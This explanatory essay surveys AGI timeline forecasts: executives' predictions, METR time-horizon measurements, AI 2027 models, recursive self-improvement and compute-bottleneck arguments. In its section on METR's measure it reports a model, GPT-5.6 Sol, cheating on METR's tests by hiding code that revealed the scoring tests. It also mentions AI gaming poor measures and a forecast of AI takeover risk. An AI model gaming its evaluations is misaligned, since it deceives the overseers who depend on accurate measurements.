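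For years OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave Microsoft a licence only to technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. By declaring it, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable systems from Microsoft. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they changed the terms so that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did.

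So OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Those incentives had gone by the Astra launch, when Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler argues that AGI had by then become a marketing term, which OpenAI could use freely. His view is close to what Altman had said, and it is a good reason not to treat the announcement as a forecast that came true.

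### Other companies

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A year later, he wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away but might also take considerably longer, a caveat that news reports tend to omit.

Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that he thought AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, a narrower test than most. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. That standard is closer to the definition in OpenAI's Charter than to Hassabis's. Zuckerberg has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI (Hanna and Bender, *The Myth of AGI*,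 2025), so a date from him would be impossible to check.

### Inside knowledge and incentives

Executives see new models before the public does. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, gives this as a reason to take them seriously. It also lists reasons for doubt: people who run AI companies were probably optimistic about AI to begin with, they need to raise money, and they have no particular skill at forecasting.

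Hassabis shares some of these doubts. He told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there might be "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things". Hanna and Bender are much harsher, arguing that AGI is a vague term that helps technology companies attract billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. Their article opens with the investor Masayoshi Son promising that AGI was "coming very, very soon" at the press conference for Stargate, a huge data-centre project.

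Executives probably gain only a modest advantage from seeing unreleased models. Hassabis says the public can use roughly what the leading labs have only a few months later. An executive who has tried the next model should be better at predicting what AI will do this year, but a few months' notice can't explain a forecast twenty years earlier than the researchers'. Executives also know which research ideas are working and how much computing power their companies have ordered. That could justify a somewhat larger difference, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

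Financial interest doesn't fully explain the executives' early dates either. Legg published his forecast the year before he co-founded DeepMind, when he had no AGI company to promote. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can also hurt a company by encouraging governments to regulate it. In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry must slow down. Altman told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that companies might have to pace releases to match progress in safety. Hassabis has said he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had arrived perhaps ten years later.

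Warnings about AI can be good advertising, since they suggest that the product is powerful. But selection is probably the more important bias. People who thought AGI was close were more likely to start companies to build it, so the founders' agreement is unsurprising and adds little evidence about the date, even if they are all sincere.

### Forecasts that have come due

By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks. Three of the five came from company leaders, and it marked all three as missed.

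Musk's prediction is the clearest miss. When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Late that year he was still predicting AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. No such system existed by then. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous list, also records that in November 2024 he named 2026 as the year for AGI. If that is right, he gave two different years within a few weeks, and all of these predictions put AGI at most about two years away.

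Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. This didn't happen across the software industry. In October 2025 he said it was already true inside Anthropic. He had not specified in March whose code he meant, and the share could be far higher at a company that builds coding models than at a bank. AI Forecast Ledger's verdict is fair if he meant programmers in general, as most listeners would have assumed.

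Altman's prediction was more cautious. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). Agents did come into use, but AI was assisting with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of the year, so any change in output was probably small. A prediction that something may happen can't be proved wrong, which is a good reason to ask executives for probabilities.

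Some predictions were right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem 14 months after Schmidt's prediction.

Todd found that company leaders, unlike most other groups, had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a company leader's forecast of six months as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's three misses don't contradict this, because a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. A one-year error is also much smaller than the researchers' 28-year error on the mathematics problem. But even with Todd's correction, Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human has not come true yet.

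### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median year of 2047 for HLMI, and LEAP's experts gave an overall median of about 2057 for AGI. Hassabis's latest range is roughly 20 to 30 years earlier than these medians.

Different definitions explain some of the difference in dates. HLMI includes physical work, which the executives' targets mostly leave out. Brockman's definition is loose enough for an existing product to meet it, so his statement does not conflict with a survey date of 2047. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match typical people, while LEAP's AGI must beat strong professionals. But Legg estimates that full AGI will come three to six years after minimal AGI, so a higher standard of ability would probably not add decades.

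Hassabis's date is almost three decades earlier than LEAP's, and differences in definition explain less of the gap for him than for the other executives. Both definitions leave out physical work. His target is in some ways harder, since a system that could rediscover general relativity would surely outperform most professionals at most desk work. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, which might add a year or two.

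Some of the remaining gap comes from comparing different kinds of statement. An executive who says that AGI "could" arrive by a certain year may not mean that the chance is 50%. 80,000 Hours instead compares the years by which each group would give a 25% chance. It estimates 2026 for company leaders, based on their statements in January 2025, and about 2032 for the AI authors. This gap is only about six years, although the leaders' figure is 80,000 Hours' own interpretation of vague remarks. LEAP's experts are still much further from the leaders, since they gave only about a 20% chance by 2039.

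The remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which presented LEAP's first results, reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened less than a year later, so on that question the executives' general view of the pace was much closer to what happened.

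Todd's correction gives a rough idea of how far to discount the executives' dates. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by up to three gives a range of late 2028 to late 2035, still well before either survey median. But Todd based the correction on forecasts that looked a few months ahead, and the last few abilities AGI needs could take much longer than the ones AI has gained so far.

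## The case that it will arrive within a few years

People who expect AGI within a few years base that view on three claims: AI's measured abilities have grown exponentially for years, AI already does part of AI research, and better AI speeds up that research, so each new step should take less time than the last. This process, in which AI helps produce better AI, is called recursive self-improvement.

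The argument is also a reply to forecasters who think the last few occupations will delay AGI for decades. If AI masters AI research first, it could then work out how to do the other jobs, so it may not have to learn each one separately.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence of steady growth is METR's series of time horizons. These horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

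METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, which in simplified form is

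*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *P*(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* were eight hours and *k* were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 33% of the time on 16-hour tasks.

A horizon is an average over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

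| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

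The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks. It put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By May the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer tasks. The Astra figure comes from that update, as does the latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

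A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If that rate continued, a horizon of one working week in late 2026 would become ten weeks in late 2027 and about two working years in late 2028. At the older rate of doubling every 196 days, it would reach only about 13 weeks by late 2028.

Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, as she admitted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The working week that METR measured for Astra is about equal to the 40 hours in her forecast, although METR used a different set of tasks.

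### What the measure leaves out

An AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't do everything an employee does in a day. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares its eight-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Time horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points.

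The November update included some tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Long tasks are also hard to time. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January version under timed conditions, so METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate,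 unless METR's better experts tended to get the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so progress in those years probably looks faster than it was, but this doesn't explain the growth since then.

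Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work may be large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's figure, but on typical tasks inside AI companies it is two or three times shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the shortfall is much bigger. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer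 than Google's.

These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Redwood's is for 50% success and Naam used extrapolated horizons instead of METR's own measurements. But a constant gap would only slightly weaken the case for early AGI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark by 18 months at the current rate. A growing gap would weaken the case much more, and Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

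### A simple model of coding speed-up

The most detailed forecast based on this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group originally predicted its arrival from time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore introduced a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

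The simple version of the new method needs only three numbers. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the present speed-up was 2x, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. If *S* is the present speed-up, then

months to Automated Coder = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (*S* − 1)]

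With *S* = 2, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, or 21 months, counting from August 2026.

The present speed-up is uncertain. A METR experiment found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The average answer from Anthropic's staff in April 2026 was 4x. The formula gives quite different dates depending on which figure is used.

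| Present speed-up | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The starting extra speed is 75 times greater in the last row than in the first, but because growth is exponential, the dates are only about two and a half years apart. Changing the threshold has even less effect. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the 2x forecast by three and a half months.

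The doubling time matters more. If the extra speed doubled every ten months instead of every five, the waits in the table would double, and the 1.04x forecast would move to early 2034. Anyone who thinks AI speeds up coding by only 4% probably also doubts the five-month doubling time, so their date could be far later than the one in the table.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is longer than the raw data suggest. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the speed-up beyond 1x doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened that doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the surveys, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

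The surveys are weak evidence. The first figure is a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different things. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and thought it showed little, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. The group correctly replies that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not create the appearance of rapid growth, but people could have become more enthusiastic, and exaggerated more, as the models improved.

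### Other methods, and the record of "AI 2027"

The group's full model also includes changes in computing power and AI's effect on its own development. It can use revenue or time horizons, as well as coding speed-up, to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The leading company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Since many other things affect revenue, including how much computing power a company reserves for customers, they assume revenue will grow more slowly than in the past, by a factor of five to seven each year.

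In the time-horizon method, the forecasters choose the length of task that an Automated Coder could complete with 80% reliability. In April Kokotajlo lowered his figure from three years to one. The Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in May. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over nine more doublings, or until the middle of 2029 at his rate of one every four months. The forecasters can get earlier dates by assuming that the doublings will speed up, but they disagree about how much, which is one reason they prefer the coding method.

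All three methods gave similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, but Lifland had already seen the simple model's output when he chose his figures for coding speed-up. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

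The group also checks how closely events are following *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. It had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

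### Revisions in both directions

When *AI 2027* came out, most of its authors thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a milestone slightly beyond an Automated Coder was 2030. By the end of 2025, his median for the Automated Coder itself had slipped to early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. The dates moved because METR's revised trend was faster, new models had kept up with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. The August update moved the dates only slightly.

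In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029, and in November he moved that milestone to 2027. Some news reports in October said he had pushed AGI back to 2034, but they were already out of date.

### AI that chooses experiments

Besides coding, AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill that researchers call taste. Taste matters because experiments use expensive computing power, and a researcher who chooses well needs fewer of them.

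Claude Opus 5 may already match expert humans in research taste on tasks whose results can be checked, according to preliminary findings from P-Zero Research that Halstead cited in the AI Futures Project's August update. He took this as a reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner as well, because if human-level taste is nearer than he had thought, human-level coding probably is too. The same evaluation led Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves.

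AI does less well on tasks without a measurable result. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

This weakness might not slow recursive self-improvement much. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can often check an idea against a benchmark, so much of their work resembles P-Zero's tasks. But they still have to choose between broad research directions, whose results may take months to appear.

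### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, provides the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR tracked Anthropic's models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

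Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration. It wrote "we guess" in attributing perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI by October 2026.

Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust because they can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it might help rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and an independent group that has seen the evidence is a better source than a company's own announcement.

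Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than double the research work. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose that each normally contributes half. If the growth of computing power doesn't change, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
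2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each. Getting two to three times the output from the same computers therefore takes four to nine times the work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. This brings Cotra's estimate for the present to about ten times.

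Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12x, close to Cotra's figure. She compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is more useful than making the team ten times larger. She calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on her assumption that researchers and computers matter equally. But if 10x were right for coding in November 2026, the simple model would put an Automated Coder only one more doubling away, around April 2027.

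### How fast the loop could run

Suppose the next generation of AI takes six months to develop and makes research twice as fast. If each later generation brings the same speedup and is no harder to develop, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and an unlimited number would fit within a year. If each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the last, the effects cancel out and every generation takes six months. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

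Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the report strengthens the first link most, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in useful work. The report also counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the loop early, though a shortage could still slow it later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence.

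The AI Futures Project made a larger change to its forecast. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply, a factor of about 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a similar factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

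All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, roughly meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, and the forecasts of LEAP's experts implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

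The group estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when the group keeps only simulations that match METR's result for November. The date is later if the simulations must also show a 1.2x speed-up in May. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

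Outside the group, Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them much.

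These forecasts are less independent than they look. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all rely on the same METR report, and most of its key evidence is secret. Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article, and the AI Futures Project includes one of Davidson's models among its methods. If METR has overestimated AI's part in the acceleration, the forecasts will probably all be wrong.

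Christiano's figure and the AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August, when it settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If the chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 is 50% at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. The AI Futures Project is itself calling for a pause, so it hopes this assumption will turn out to be wrong.

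## The case that it will take longer

People who expect AGI later have three main reasons. AI research may need computing power and experiments that faster thinking can't replace. Current methods may not produce some abilities that every human worker has. Companies may take decades to reorganise around AI, however good it gets. The first two problems would delay AGI itself, but slow adoption would mostly delay its effects, so someone could accept the third argument and still expect AGI next year.

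### Thinking is only part of research

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, is a leading defender of the bottleneck argument. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that AI research needs real-world data and chips for experiments as well as ideas. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips or data, the researchers would soon be waiting to use the same chips.

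Suppose a research project takes 20 days, with 10 spent thinking and coding and 10 spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed set of chips. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days, a speed-up of about 1.8x. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the 10 days of waiting would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2x.

The ceiling disappears if better thinking can partly replace experiments, for instance by picking more informative ones. The last column below uses Cotra's square-root rule, which assumes such a trade-off.

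| Thinking becomes faster by | Research speed-up if experiments take a fixed half of the time | Research speed-up if thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 32x |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the middle column and 1 in the last. Any value below 1 means that the fixed input eventually sets a ceiling. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on four AI labs between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model found that computing power and researchers' work can replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, which means a realistic experiment needs more computing power, they found that the two cannot.

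METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled counts against a ceiling as low as 2x, because by Cotra's calculation better methods must already be arriving two to three times as fast. But the finding is compatible with a higher ceiling. If experiments took up a fifth of research time and thinking the rest, making the thinking ten times as fast would make research 3.6 times as fast, and no further speedup in thinking could take it past 5x. That is well below the 20x in Erdil's picture of a runaway loop, where ten years of progress happen in about six months.

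The size of the doubling is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other labs. He adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the loop stalling immediately, but the bottlenecks Erdil describes could still appear later.

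Some useful ideas may also be hard to find with small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs that help only in large models, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A million automated researchers who could each run only a tiny test might discard the next such idea. However, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, which suggests that a shortage of thinking has sometimes slowed progress too.

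### Would the loop keep itself going?

Even with enough chips for experiments, each improvement uses up an idea that nobody can discover again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could overcome this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It also has to get more work out of each chip, since the same chips are spread over more and more tasks.

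The model measures each kind of progress by its return. If doubling the total research done so far makes chips more than twice as productive, the return on efficiency is above 1 and the gain is more than enough to sustain the next round. Tadepalli's central estimates were 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, which it did in 49% of the simulations.

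That figure does not rebut Erdil's argument, because the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Including them would probably lower the figure. Erdil similarly wrote in his 2025 essay that a self-sustaining loop would be about as likely as not if his bottleneck arguments failed.

Other estimates vary widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports returns of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September, but METR reported one six weeks later. Tadepalli found that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so for now the answer can depend on the choice of data.

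A self-improvement loop can also speed up progress without causing runaway growth. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential, even with AI at the centre of its own development. If investment in chips slowed, the trend in time horizons might slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that the two would slow in proportion, although its model assumes there is no self-sustaining software loop.

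### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the date

Erdil discussed these questions with Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both attributed most of the gap to the software loop. Kokotajlo expected progress to accelerate a lot once AI had fully automated AI research.

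Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, much earlier than it used to be.

| Forecast made | Target | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Any job that could be done remotely | about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Any job that could be done remotely | about 2055 |
| April 2025 | All remote work | about 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The targets differ slightly. If "full automation" includes physical work, his views have changed even more than the difference between the dates. His median is also well before the 2057 implied by LEAP's experts, so he is a sceptic only compared with people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

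Erdil based the date he gave in April 2025 on two rough calculations. In the first, he put the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year and asked when the AI industry might earn that much. Extrapolating from the revenue growth of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, he got seven or eight years. But he expected growth to slow as it had for internet companies, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and at most twice more, after inflation, in the following 25 years.

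The second calculation compared chips with brains. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁵, so the chips matched about four million brains. Twenty more years of falling prices, with spending of $10 trillion a year, would bring the total to about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He acknowledged that human-level AI could arrive much sooner if it needed far less computing than a brain.

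Revenue is the measure he trusts most, and it has grown faster than he expected. He recalled in an Epoch AI podcast that in 2023 he thought a leading lab might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in under three years. His view of the software loop has also changed. In April 2025 he put the chance of a tenfold acceleration without many more chips at about 10% over the next decade. By November 2026 he put the chance of a runaway loop in the next three years at 10–20%.

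### Patel's answers to objections

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, had been closer to Erdil's view. In June 2025 an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site called AI's inability to learn continually "a huge bottleneck". Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics helped to change Patel's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of producing powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want new concepts while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas could be very profitable for those companies, even if mathematicians would find the same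 approach tedious.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers further objections from readers. One reader said that AI was nowhere near this good in his own job. Patel agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he notes that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, because improvements in training methods carry over across tasks. If AI learns to do AI research, he expects a similar jump within a year, including in video editing.

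Another reader, Cindy Wu, argued that defining a good measure of progress takes most of the work. An AI that pursues a poor measure will learn to game it. Patel lists measures that he considers hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that recent progress in pretraining is due more to better data than to better model designs. In a study he commissioned, the gains came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

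These are good answers to the claim that AI research can't be measured at all, but they are less convincing about the last stretch to AGI. A model can get better at predicting text without becoming a reliable employee, and models' cheating on METR's tests shows how hard it is to write a measure they cannot game. The answers also don't address Erdil's main objection, because all these measurements use chips.

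### Abilities that current AI may lack

The AAAI survey suggested that many AI researchers suspect current methods lack something essential. Erdil offers a general explanation, Moravec's paradox. Evolution improved the abilities that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects and adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, over hundreds of millions of years. It did not select for skill at chess, so human players vary enormously, and machines passed the best of them long ago. If so, AI's most impressive feats are weak evidence of how close it is to doing ordinary jobs.

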